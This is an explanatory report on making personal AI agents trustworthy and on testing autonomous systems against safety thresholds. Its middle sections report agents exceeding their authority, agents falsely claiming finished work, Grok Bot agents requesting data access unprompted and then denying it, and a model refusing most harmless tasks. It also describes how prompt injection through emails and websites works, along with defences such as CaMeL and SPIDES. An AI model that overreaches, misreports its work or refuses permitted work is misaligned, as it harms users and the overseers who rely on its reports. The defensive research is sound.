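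Zhang and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that someone who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authority in one of them. Their tasks derive from known failures, and each includes a pressure to overstep. Everyday errands probably contain fewer such pressures, and commercial products may have approval steps that the simulation leaves out. The test could also miss failures, because the judge counts only the actions listed in the contract and each run lasted at most five minutes and 35 turns. It can't show what happens over weeks of use in real accounts.

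The benchmark is more useful for comparing systems than for predicting a user's experience. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its scope in 13.5% of runs in OpenAI's harness and 18.9% in Anthropic's, so a developer who changes the software around a model can't assume the old rate still applies.

### Overreach and needless asking

An assistant could avoid most overreach by asking about everything, but needless questions are also a failure. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) includes both overreach and needless questions in its classification of the ways agents depart from what users expect when they delegate work. The researchers used a language model to search 163,487 posts written in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. It identified 4,367 posts that reported such failures, with 6,623 instances in 23 categories. The table gives seven of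 these categories.

| What the agent did | Instances | Share of all instances |
|---|---|---|
| Kept running without making progress | 1,017 | 15.4% |
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 863 | 13.0% |
| Misreported its own actions | 679 | 10.3% |
| Acted outside the task | 498 | 7.5% |
| Took a consequential step without asking | 276 | 4.2% |
| Exposed information | 163 | 2.5% |
| Asked when it should have proceeded | 81 | 1.2% |

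Reports of agents acting outside the task or without asking outnumber reports of needless asking by more than nine to one. This ratio is not a reliable measure of how often each failure happens, because people are more likely to post about a deleted folder than about an unnecessary question, and most of the posts come from communities where people discuss coding or run their own models. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users, each of whom rated five categories. How often a failure appeared on Reddit did not correlate with how many of these participants had experienced it.

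The participants rated needless asking among the least serious failures, at 1.9 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.1 for exposing information. Yet an assistant that asks 20 unnecessary questions a day, each taking 15 seconds to answer, still uses about 30 hours of its owner's time a year. A company that relied on complaints to decide how often its assistant should ask would probably make it ask too much.

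Participants also expected the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice. Their most common long-term remedy was to change the agent's instructions, which made up 36% of the remedies from people who had experienced a failure. Yue's instructions were already clear, so if compaction removed them, better wording would not have saved her emails.

### False reports of finished work

Someone who doesn't watch an agent work has to rely on its report. *MCAIR* (2026), a paper on monitoring agents, describes a failure in which the agent's final report presents a task as complete but the record of its actions doesn't support this. The definition covers any such mismatch, whether or not the agent intended to deceive, so a tester can identify a false report by comparing it with the record.

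In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations with agents that used older models. The agents failed in 1,730 of them. In 45% of the airline failures and 47% of the retail failures, the agent claimed success in its closing message. One agent told a customer that the airline had refunded $686 when the airline's database contained no refund. If every successful airline run also ended with a claim of success, about 11% of all success claims in the airline runs were false.

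In telecom tasks, only 3% of failures ended this way. The simulated customer in these tasks could check the result independently, and Advani suggests that such checks discourage false claims. Telecom was the only setting with these checks, so the study can't separate their effect from that of other features of telecom tasks.

Other language models that read the conversation were poor at catching these false reports of success. Given one false report and one true one, the best model Advani tried would have picked out the false one at most 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models tended to treat confident closing language as evidence that the agent had done the work. To check a rebooking, an assistant should therefore look up the reservation on the airline's site instead of rereading its own messages.

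Newer models also misreport their work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, sets of files to review. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent skipped at least one file, reading none of its distinctive lines. In 80.4% of those runs, the final report was misleading: it claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. All the files fitted within the models' context windows, so lack of space wasn't the reason. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as those that had opened every file.

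These percentages come from reviews of code and documents, so they may not apply to personal errands. But searching a year of email for unpaid bills is a similar task, and a report of "no unpaid bills" would look the same whether the assistant had read every message or half of them.

A false report may also come from a gap in the agent's own records. In November 2026 the security company NewCore reported that two Grok Bot agents had sent 31 requests over five days for access to NewCore employees' email, calendars and other services, without being told to. Cybernews' *Grok Bot kept trying to access company data* describes how one employee told an agent four times in an afternoon not to act on its own. The agent promised to stop offering recurring check-ins but sent more requests the next morning. When questioned by an employee, it denied making any requests and claimed to have been idle overnight.

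NewCore found the requests because its employees' agents have to go through a gateway, which logged and blocked all 31. The requests did not appear in Grok Bot's own logs, according to UA.News' *Grok Bot AI agent sent 31 data access requests without user commands*. NewCore develops such gateways, so it has a commercial interest in the finding. It says Grok Bot's makers confirmed that the requests came from a built-in feature that periodically checks connected services for things to do. The makers have since added a setting that lets administrators turn the feature off, but it is on by default.

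That explanation suggests how the promise and the denial could both be false. If the background feature ran separately from the chat, an instruction typed there may never have reached it, and the model answering the employee may have had no record of what the feature had done. In that case, a more honest model would have given the same wrong answer, and an owner without a separate log would have had little reason to doubt it.

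## Building a personal assistant that can be trusted to act

Suppose an airline cancels a flight, and the traveller tells an assistant, "Tidy my inbox and rebook my flight." The assistant should split this request and do each job with separate permissions. Tidying the inbox requires reading thousands of messages and moving many of them, while rebooking requires reading one or two messages, spending money and giving up a ticket. If the assistant treats the request as one task, it holds all of these permissions at once, and a mistake about an email could lead to a payment.

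### Narrow permissions that expire

Security engineers follow a principle called least privilege, under which a program has only the access its current task requires, and only until the task ends. For this request, the permissions might look like this:

| | Tidying the inbox | Rebooking the flight |
|---|---|---|
| May read | All messages | Messages from the airline; that week's calendar |
| May change | Folders and labels | One booking |
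| May spend | Nothing | Up to €200, on a refundable ticket |
| May not | Send, permanently delete or open links | Touch other bookings or the traveller's profile |
| Expires | After two hours | Once the new ticket is confirmed, or after 24 hours |

The tidying job can read everything but cannot send it anywhere. That protection would disappear if the two jobs could exchange messages freely, as Shane Mac's two agents apparently did before his bank balances reached a company channel.

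Some people prefer to grant no access. CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* quotes Hed Kovetz, a cybersecurity expert who would love the help but won't let Meta's Muse or OpenAI's Dots into his email, bank or health records. He fears that others could exploit the agents or that the agents could exceed their instructions. Narrow permissions would let someone like him try an assistant on one folder first.

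Commercial products have not always made it easy to limit or withdraw an agent's permissions. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five products in May and June 2026. In Claude Cowork, they found no way within the app to withdraw access to a folder, because old sessions kept that access. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, offered no permission settings for that browser and opened Gmail freely. Only six of the 21 research prototypes they surveyed clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. The products may have changed since, but putting an expiry date on permissions still helps, because users forget what they have granted.

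### Rules enforced outside the model

A model can lose or ignore an instruction, as Summer Yue's agent did when it deleted her emails. A safer design stores the rules where the model can't edit them and puts a gateway, an ordinary program, between the model and every service. The model proposes an action, such as "archive message 4,417" or "pay the airline €180". The gateway compares the proposal with the rules and then carries it out, refuses it or asks the user. Only the gateway holds the passwords, so the model can't bypass it.

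The rules should cover the effects of an assistant's actions, however it produces them. A spending limit has to cover scheduled and background jobs as well as store credit, which may be how Annica Benning's agent bought a swimsuit without her approval.

A gateway can easily check an amount against a limit, but to apply a rule to an unfamiliar tool it must first work out what the tool does. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built a gateway in which a language model reads each tool's description and assigns the tool to categories such as spending or deleting. In a simulation of rules that banned each category, the gateway failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked, and stopped 4% that it should have let through. Referring uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses to 11% but raised needless interruptions to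 7%. The test deliberately included ambiguous tools, so an everyday set might produce fewer errors. Even so, a designer whose assistant uses a dozen known tools should label them by hand.

### Tidying the inbox: plan, undo and stop

Suppose a user's inbox holds 4,000 messages. Before moving any, the assistant shows a plan to archive 1,900 newsletters, 600 delivery notices and 300 expired offers, and to leave 1,160 messages alone. It also lists 40 it couldn't classify. The user can open each group, look at examples and remove anything that doesn't belong, then approve all 2,800 changes at once. Approving them one at a time, at three seconds each, would take 140 minutes, about as long as doing the job by hand.

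The gateway should also enforce the approved plan as a limit. If it allows actions only on the 2,800 messages on the list, the assistant can't extend the job to the rest of the inbox when it no longer follows the instructions.

Archiving is better than deleting because the user can reverse it. The gateway records each message's original folder and labels so that one command can restore all the messages. The assistant can begin with a batch of 50 messages and compare the result with the mail service's records. Agents often report success after failing, so the assistant's own report is not evidence that the batch succeeded. If 50 messages left the inbox but only 49 reached the archive, the assistant should halt and find the missing one.

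A stop button has to act on the gateway. One press withdraws every permission, and the gateway blocks the next action whatever the model is doing. The button can then work from a phone, a watch or any web browser, so nobody has to run to a computer as Yue did.

The faster an assistant acts, the more damage it can do before its owner stops it. If it archives ten messages a second and the owner takes 30 seconds to notice a problem and press the stop button, it will have archived 300 messages. At one message a second, it will have archived only 30. The whole job would then take 47 minutes, which hardly matters when nobody is waiting for it.

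Undo should be a separate button, because someone who stops the job may want to keep the changes made so far. Neither button can recall a payment that has already reached the airline, so the gateway should report any such payment as soon as the user presses stop. The rebooking job should buy the new ticket before giving up the old one, so that a user who presses stop between the two steps still has a ticket.

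### When to ask for approval

For mistakes that cost only time, the assistant can compare the cost of a question with the cost of an error. Asking is worthwhile if

qC > t,

where q is the chance that the assistant would otherwise choose wrongly, C is the time needed to put the mistake right, and t is the time the question takes. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the traveller wants a different day, and a wrong ticket takes 300 minutes to sort out. The expected loss is 30 minutes, so a half-minute question is well worth it. A newsletter that takes six seconds to retrieve is different. At the same 10% chance of error, the expected loss is 0.6 seconds, and any question would take longer. Actions that could seriously harm other people need approval whatever this calculation gives.

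The formula assumes that people consider each question, but they do so less when there are many. If 199 requests in 200 are harmless, careful reading rarely helps, and people soon learn to approve requests without reading them. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, warns that people who face constant requests may end up approving everything. He notes that even Troy Hunt, a security researcher, fell for a fraudulent email when he was jet-lagged.

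Letting users set rules in advance looks like a good remedy. Yan tested it in August 2026 with 113 Americans from outside the software industry. Each supervised the same simulated day, in which a scripted assistant attempted 18 actions involving email, a calendar and an airport trip. The user's goals required 11 of these, while the other seven went further, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

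One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a language model had allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. Members of the third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Approve each action | Model reviews first | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
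| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Overreaching requests approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The group with its own rules blocked the fewest overreaching actions. After statistical adjustment, it blocked 20 percentage points fewer than the group that approved everything (95% confidence interval: 8 to 32 points). It also blocked about 15 points fewer than the second group, but that difference was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups let most of the required actions go ahead. They also felt equally in control, so a designer can't rely on that feeling as a sign of safety.

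The rules gave little protection because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask", which meant the assistant still had to ask them before acting. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically.

Some of these approvals may have been sensible. Nearly everyone who was asked let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, and a real traveller might be grateful for the call. But fatigue or carelessness probably also played a part. Participants approved 24 of the 56 requests to take actions they had earlier said the assistant should never take.

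The study was short and involved no real money or data. Its third group received requests only in categories they had set to "ask", so the higher approval rate doesn't show that writing rules makes people careless. Recruitment was also not fully random, because Yan added people to the third group later. The people recruited before then showed a similar gap, of 25 points.

The second group's results suggest a different design, in which the reviewing model refuses questionable actions instead of asking the user about them. The model referred all seven overreaching actions to participants, along with three of the eleven required ones. Refusing all ten would have blocked every overreach, but also three required actions. One set of decisions about 18 scripted actions is weak evidence about reviewing models in general, but in this test human approval was a weaker safeguard than the model's review.

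A designer should therefore encourage rules that settle whether the assistant may act and are narrow enough for people to accept, such as "never post publicly" or "pay this airline up to €200 for a refundable ticket." Yan proposes that an assistant could suggest such a rule after the user approves several similar actions, such as messages to one recipient. For reversible actions, a short countdown could replace the approval request, giving the user time to cancel.

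The remaining requests for approval should be rare and specific. For the flight, one screen can show the old and new times, the full price, the refund terms and what the assistant will cancel. If the user doesn't answer, the assistant shouldn't buy anything. The settings must also work as labeled. Michael and Roesner found that Claude's "needs approval" setting sometimes let an automatic reviewer decide, and Claude created an email draft without asking. A draft is harmless, but the user had asked to be consulted.

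### Why an email can pass for an instruction

A language model receives the user's request and the emails it reads as one stream of text. The request may come first or carry a label, but the model processes all the text the same way. Willison, who named the resulting security problem "prompt injection", says no known method reliably makes a model follow instructions in one kind of text while safely treating another kind only as data.

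Even an honest message can cause this confusion. An airline might write "Cancel your original booking to claim a refund" as advice to the traveller, but an assistant might act on it before finding another seat. A hostile sender can exploit the same weakness, and anyone who knows the user's address can send an email.

### Separating instructions from data

In 2023 Willison proposed dividing the work between two models. One plans the task and uses the tools but never reads untrusted text, and the other reads that text but can't use any tools. CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, adds a program that tracks where each piece of information came from. It could handle the flight like this:

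1. The planning model, which has read only the user's request, writes a short program: find the airline's message, extract the booking reference, look up the booking and list other flights.
2. The reading model extracts the reference from the message.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and marks the reference as coming from an email.
4. Before each action, the interpreter checks these marks against the rules. It may send the reference to the airline's site, but if an email supplied a new address for a payment, it would need the user's approval.

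The program is written before the reading model opens the email, so the email can't add a step. It can still supply a false value, such as the wrong date, which the program will use if the rules allow. The protection may also fail when several agents work together. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that protecting each agent with CaMeL didn't fully protect the group, because one agent can receive another's untrusted data as a trusted instruction.

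With this protection, agents complete fewer tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with five models on 112 multi-step professional tasks. It lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. *AgentSys* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports that no attack succeeded against CaMeL, but that agents using it completed only 30% of ordinary tasks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel jobs. CaMeL can also be slow. *ToolFence* (2026) timed it at 82 seconds per task, compared with 6 seconds with no defence and 10 for its own system, which approves expected actions without consulting a model.

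Newer designs lose less. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence for web-browsing agents. The defence hides untrusted or private parts of each page from the main model. The model can ask to see a hidden part, but from then on the user must approve any action that the revealed text might have influenced in a harmful way. The researchers gave five models 56 ordinary tasks on 28 simulated websites.

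| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, SPIDES |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58% | 67% |

Opus 5.5 did better with the defence because its provider's safety filters blocked some tasks that involved passwords or fraudulent messages, and the defence avoided some of these refusals by hiding that material. No attack in the test succeeded against SPIDES. But the design needs website owners to label which parts of their pages are trustworthy, and few have a reason to do so yet. It also requested an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, and the researchers assumed that the user would always recognise an unsafe request, which Yan's participants fell far short of doing.

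Defences that let an assistant complete more tasks can also let more attacks succeed. In a comparison using small models, *CapLite* (2026) found that assistants with three rival defences completed 6 to 12 percentage points more tasks under attack than those with its own system. The rival defences let between 214 and 676 attacks succeed, while CapLite let none through.

Requests are hardest when the user wants the assistant to follow an email, as in "do what my accountant asks". *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that most defences can't support tasks whose next step depends on what the agent reads. The assistant can show the user a list of the accountant's requests and follow the ones the user approves.

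Tidying an inbox needs a much simpler system. The reading model can examine each message separately and return one of three answers: keep, archive or unsure. A hostile email can at most cause the model to misfile that one message, which the user can find in the archive.

CaMeL's creators write that "prompt injection attacks are not fully solved", and that users bear the burden of writing and maintaining the rules. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report prepared for Australia's industry department, says that governing even a single agent is not a solved problem, and that researchers often disagree on how to address its failures or gauge how often they occur.

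### Rebooking when something goes wrong

The assistant should ask its questions at the start, while the traveller is still there to answer. It needs to know whether the traveller must still arrive before Thursday's meeting, because that decides which flights would work. It doesn't need to ask what "tidy" means, because archiving is safe whatever the traveller meant.

Suppose the assistant then pays for a seat and the airline's site doesn't respond. The payment may have failed, or it may have gone through without the reply arriving. Before trying again, the assistant should check the airline's records for a new ticket. If the airline supports it, the assistant can also attach a unique reference to each purchase, so that the airline recognises a repeated request and charges only once.

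A planning model that can't see the results has to prepare for such events in advance. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Under each plan, the agent observes the screen, checks that it matches what the planner expected, and only then acts. This made the plans much longer, with about 40 branches each, compared with 4 for the simpler AgentDojo tasks. Roughly half of each plan was fallbacks that went unused in a given run. Even so, the agents kept at most 57% of leading models' performance without the defence, so preparing for errors in advance doesn't yet replace reacting to them.

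Different errors call for different responses. If a search times out, the assistant can try again, up to a limit. If the price has risen from €180 to €230, the traveller's approval no longer applies. If the gateway refuses an action, the assistant should report the refusal and not look for another way to get the same result, since an agent that treats a refusal as an obstacle will search for gaps in the rules.

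An assistant should sometimes leave a task unfinished. If no suitable flight costs under €200, it should leave the old booking alone so the traveller keeps any right to a refund or a free replacement. It can list the two closest options and the time by which the traveller must choose. A traveller who expects to be unreachable can set a default beforehand, such as taking the cheapest refundable flight that arrives on time, up to €250.

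### Trained limits and enforced limits

Developers can also train the model to stay within limits, including in situations that nobody wrote a rule for. For example, a well-trained model might have detected that the "$1" James Frakes's agent sent to land buyers made no sense, even though he had authorised follow-up messages.

But training only makes violations less likely. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, even the best configuration took unauthorised actions in about a tenth of runs. Zverev and colleagues note that attackers have repeatedly defeated trained defences by adapting to them. Willison considers a 99% detection rate a failing grade in security, because an attacker can keep looking for the remaining 1%. That standard is fair for an inbox that strangers can write to, but too strict for honest mistakes, because no attacker is looking for ways to cause them.

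Training can also make a model too cautious. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks in MultiAgentDojo, their version of AgentDojo for groups of agents. They suspect that the model associated features of this security test with attacks, so such refusals may be rarer in ordinary use.

Rules enforced outside the model don't depend on its judgement, so a spending limit of €200 holds however confused the model becomes. This enforcement fails when a rule is wrong or too broad, the gateway mislabels a tool, or the enforcing software has a bug. Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 systems and found that none had enforcement that was formally verified, meaning proved to always apply the rules correctly. They argue that verifying this software is worth the effort because it is small compared with a language model.

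Spending money, deleting data and handling private information therefore need enforced limits, and training can reduce the errors that remain within those limits. Some mistakes will still get through. The assistant might buy a refundable €180 ticket for a flight that lands an hour after the traveller's meeting, because the meeting was in a work calendar it had no permission to read. The purchase breaks no rule, and the model has no information suggesting a mistake. The traveller could still notice the arrival time on the approval screen and reject the purchase, or get a refund afterwards.

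## Testing whether the threshold has been met

A travel assistant that makes 20 correct bookings in a row may still get one in ten wrong on average, because an assistant with that error rate has about a 12% chance of getting 20 in a row right. Anyone claiming that a machine meets its threshold therefore first needs to know how long a run of correct results has to be to support the claim.

### What a clean record proves

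Suppose a system fails each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of p or worse at 95% confidence, a tester needs enough trials that a system with that rate would produce a clean record at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. The tester therefore needs about 3/p trials without a failure. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the tester can use it to calculate how much testing each threshold from earlier sections requires.

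| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free record needed |
|---|---|
| An assistant gets 1 booking in 100 wrong | 300 bookings |
| A home robot injures someone once in a million handlings | 3 million handlings |
| A taxi fleet causes a serious injury once in 26 million trips | 78 million trips, or three years at 500,000 a week |
| A car causes as many deaths per mile as human drivers | 275 million miles |

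RAND's figure of 275 million miles comes from dividing 3 by the 2013 American death rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles. A single failure during the test raises the requirement from 3/p to about 4.7/p, and two raise it to 6.3/p. Testers should fix the length of the test beforehand, because otherwise they can stop when the results happen to look good.

Confirming a small improvement, such as the 10% required by the most permissive policy RAND modelled, takes far more driving. Over 25 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 270 deaths and cars that were 10% safer would cause about 245. Either number could easily vary by 25 or so by chance, so driving that far would give only a 50% chance of confirming the improvement.

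By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost the 275 million that RAND's rule requires. The distance alone doesn't meet the rule, which also requires that the same system drove every mile and that none of the miles involved a fatal crash. Strictly, the count restarts whenever the software changes, because each release may change the risk. Waymo drove about 92 million miles in the first half of 2026 in the four cities of Jang's insurance study. At that pace, one version would need about 18 months without changes to cover the distance, and no responsible developer would leave known faults in place for that long.

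Discarding the whole driving record after each software release is too strict in practice. A release that changes how the car parks is unlikely to affect its brakes, so the developer can keep the evidence about the brakes and repeat the parking tests. Deciding what to keep is harder when engineers retrain a single large network, because retraining may change behaviour they didn't intend to alter. The miles driven before the change are still some evidence of safety, but nobody has a reliable formula for how much weight to give them.

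### Scenario tests and simulated traffic

Developers can't rely on road driving to expose a car to every danger, so they also stage dangerous situations. In a scenario test, another vehicle or a dummy pedestrian repeats a risky move many times with small variations. Engineers can run far more variations in simulation, where nobody gets hurt if the car fails.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies both methods to Autoware.Universe, open-source software for Level 4 driving. The main tests simulated driving at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track for automated vehicles, in daylight and good weather with a 30 mph speed limit.

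Their first test resembles a driving licence exam, with 14 competencies such as following another car or making an unprotected left turn. For cut-ins, in which another car moves into the lane ahead, the researchers took 11,701 real examples from a driving dataset. They rated the difficulty of each possible case by how hard the automated car would have to brake compared with human drivers in similar situations, and chose more of the difficult cases. The software faced each case three times and failed the competency if it had a collision in any run.

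Autoware.Universe passed 6 of the 14 competencies. It hit people crossing away from a crosswalk in 79% of tests, the same situation that Uber's car mishandled in Tempe. It collided with oncoming vehicles that strayed into its lane in 71% of tests, and with left-turning vehicles in 56%. It drove very cautiously in most of the competencies it passed. For example, it overreacted to 81% of vehicles cutting in front of it.

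A pass is weaker evidence than it may seem. The cut-in test had 36 cases, so by the rule of three, a result with no collisions is still consistent with a collision rate of up to about 8% on cases of that difficulty. Fails can also reflect very different collision rates. The software failed the unprotected left turn competency, for example, although it collided in only 3% of those turns. A developer should therefore look at the collision rates before deciding what to repair.

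The second test estimated how often the software would crash in ordinary traffic. Liu and colleagues built simulated traffic whose human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to the real Michigan figure of 3.00. Crashes that rare would make the test slow, so they made the surrounding drivers do dangerous things more often and corrected for this in the count. For example, if a dangerous cut-in normally happens once in 100,000 encounters, the simulator can produce one in every 100 and count each resulting crash as a thousandth of a crash. This technique, called importance sampling, gives the right average as long as the simulator has the correct real-world frequency of each danger.

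The test recorded 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. Human drivers leave many minor crashes unreported, so the true ratio may be closer to 500, but even then the software would be far from ready. The test also showed that the car stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, a fault nobody had been looking for. The developers fixed it after Liu and colleagues reported it.

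Autoware.Universe is mainly a research platform, so its results aren't evidence of how commercial cars would do. The researchers also took a Tesla running Full Self-Driving to the real track, where it passed both competencies they tried. They present this as a demonstration that the method works with physical cars, and two competencies are too few to judge a car by. The 14 competencies represent crash types that made up 63% of reported crashes in the local county. The simulated drivers crash at a realistic rate, but a simulated camera may not have the same trouble with glare or dirt as a real one.

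### Waymo's record against human drivers

Data from real roads don't depend on how realistic a simulator is, but they become available only after the cars are carrying passengers. Waymo compares the number of crashes its cars had through June 2026 with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

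| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| An injury, with a pedestrian involved | 93 | 7 | 93% | 85% to 97% |
| An injury, with a cyclist involved | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
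| An injury, with one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36% to 58% |

The intervals account only for random variation in Waymo's crash counts and treat the human rates as exact. They are narrower where Waymo had more crashes. The count of three in the first row is also slightly uncertain, because Waymo relies on police reports to classify serious injuries and leaves a crash out of this category if it can't get the report in time. If three cases were missing, the reduction would be 90% instead of 95%.

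Rear-end crashes showed the least improvement and now account for nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. Waymo counts every crash regardless of fault, and a car can do little about a driver who hits it from behind. Waymo's cars could still contribute to these crashes if they brake more abruptly than the drivers behind them expect.

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined an earlier period for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded American research body. Waymo has to report many contacts so slight that a human driver would never call the police. To make the comparison with human drivers fair, the researchers read descriptions of 736 crashes of Level 4 vehicles from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. They counted 22% as reportable or possibly reportable.

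Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes. Their rate was 0.32 times the human rate, with a 95% interval of 0.25 to 0.40. For crashes with injuries, the ratio was 0.19, with an interval of 0.11 to 0.32. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into Waymo's cars 40% less often, though the interval for that reduction just includes zero.

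Some categories contain too few crashes to interpret. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% above the human rate, based on two crashes. Its rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% above the human rate, based on three crashes, and the interval ran from 62% lower to nearly four times as high. In Waymo's later, larger dataset, the rate of injury crashes with cyclists is well below the human rate.

### Objections to the comparisons

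Waymo's researchers chose the methods and wrote most of the studies. They published the method in journals, including in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which covered 56.7 million miles. Waymo also releases its data so that others can repeat the calculation. The study by Teoh and colleagues better addresses the concern that Waymo is evaluating itself, because outsiders reached a similar conclusion by a different method.

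Their independence is limited, though, because Waymo supplied both the mileage and the crash descriptions. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found that the wording of such descriptions matters. Jang used a language model to classify which vehicle struck the other, based on reports from all the operators. In 26 crashes, the operators' own data on the point of contact indicated that the automated vehicle struck the other, but the model classified only seven that way. Teoh and colleagues recommend requiring mileage and damage to be reported in standard codes, which would reduce this problem.

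Comparing a self-driving car with the average driver sets a low standard, as discussed earlier. Waymo replies that the comparison measures the effect of replacing today's driving, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. This reply is reasonable but doesn't fully answer the objection. In the earlier example, nine tenths of drivers crash at 56% of the average rate. A car with 82% fewer injury crashes than average would still have about 68% fewer than those drivers. Because Waymo's advantage is so large, the objection is weaker than it would be for a car only slightly better than average.

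The human rate also depends heavily on how researchers calculate it. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo adds an estimate of the 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report, which raises its benchmark by about half. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from geography, since Waymo gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars drive most, while Teoh and colleagues average over the whole urban area. Waymo's injury crash rate was below the human rate by both methods, 90% by its own and 76% by theirs, so anyone who quotes a percentage should say which benchmark it uses.

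A simpler mistake is to compare Waymo's crash rate with the national number of crashes per mile, which can make Waymo look worse than it is. Waymo's rate counts its own vehicles, so the right comparison is the national number of crashed vehicles per mile. In 2022, the United States had about 1.9 reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle.

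**Empty cars.** Nearly half of the 64 Waymo vehicles had nobody inside, which left fewer people to injure. Jang found that 28% of driverless vehicles' crashes injured someone, compared with 66% of human-driven vehicles' crashes. The share was 44% for driverless vehicles with passengers, so empty vehicles explain about 42% of the gap. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not a car is occupied, and that its reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as its reduction in injury crashes. This suggests that its cars also have fewer severe impacts.

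According to Quartz (2026), analysts object that the cars drive only on city streets that Waymo has mapped beforehand. Both comparisons leave out human driving on freeways, so they don't compare Waymo's easy miles with other people's hard ones. However, they can't correct for time of day, because Waymo's mileage data for human drivers are yearly averages. Waymo's cities also get little snow. The figures therefore support a claim about surface streets in these cities, but not about the freeways from which California barred the cars.

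Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes because it hasn't driven far enough to detect a difference. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash of a Level 4 vehicle in their data, but human drivers would have had only about one in Waymo's 50 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have about a one-in-three chance of having no fatal crashes over that distance. At the same rate, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles, and a fleet that had two would still not have shown an improvement at 95% confidence.

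Waymo offers simulation as a substitute. When its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, the software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The first result was partly guaranteed, because software that doesn't speed or drive drunk won't cause those kinds of crashes. A simulation of past human crashes also can't include new kinds that only automated cars cause, such as when the Cruise taxi tried to pull over with a woman underneath it. The large fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, but the road data don't yet prove it.

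### Small trials of home robots

Makers of home robots have far less data. If a robot clears a table successfully in 18 of 20 trials, its measured success rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. A robot with a true success rate of 68% would succeed 18 or more times in only about one in 40 sets of 20 trials, and a robot with a true rate of about 99% would succeed 18 or fewer times about as rarely.

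| Successes | Measured rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 68% to 99% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 82% to 95% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 90% | 88% to 92% |

A robot that succeeds in 14 of 20 trials has a 95% confidence interval of 46% to 88% for its true success rate, so 20 trials each can't settle whether it is worse than a robot that succeeds in 18. Selective reporting makes small trials even more misleading. A robot with a true success rate of 80% will score 18 or better in about one in five sessions of 20 trials. If its maker runs ten sessions and publishes only the best, there is a 90% chance that the published score will be 18 or better.

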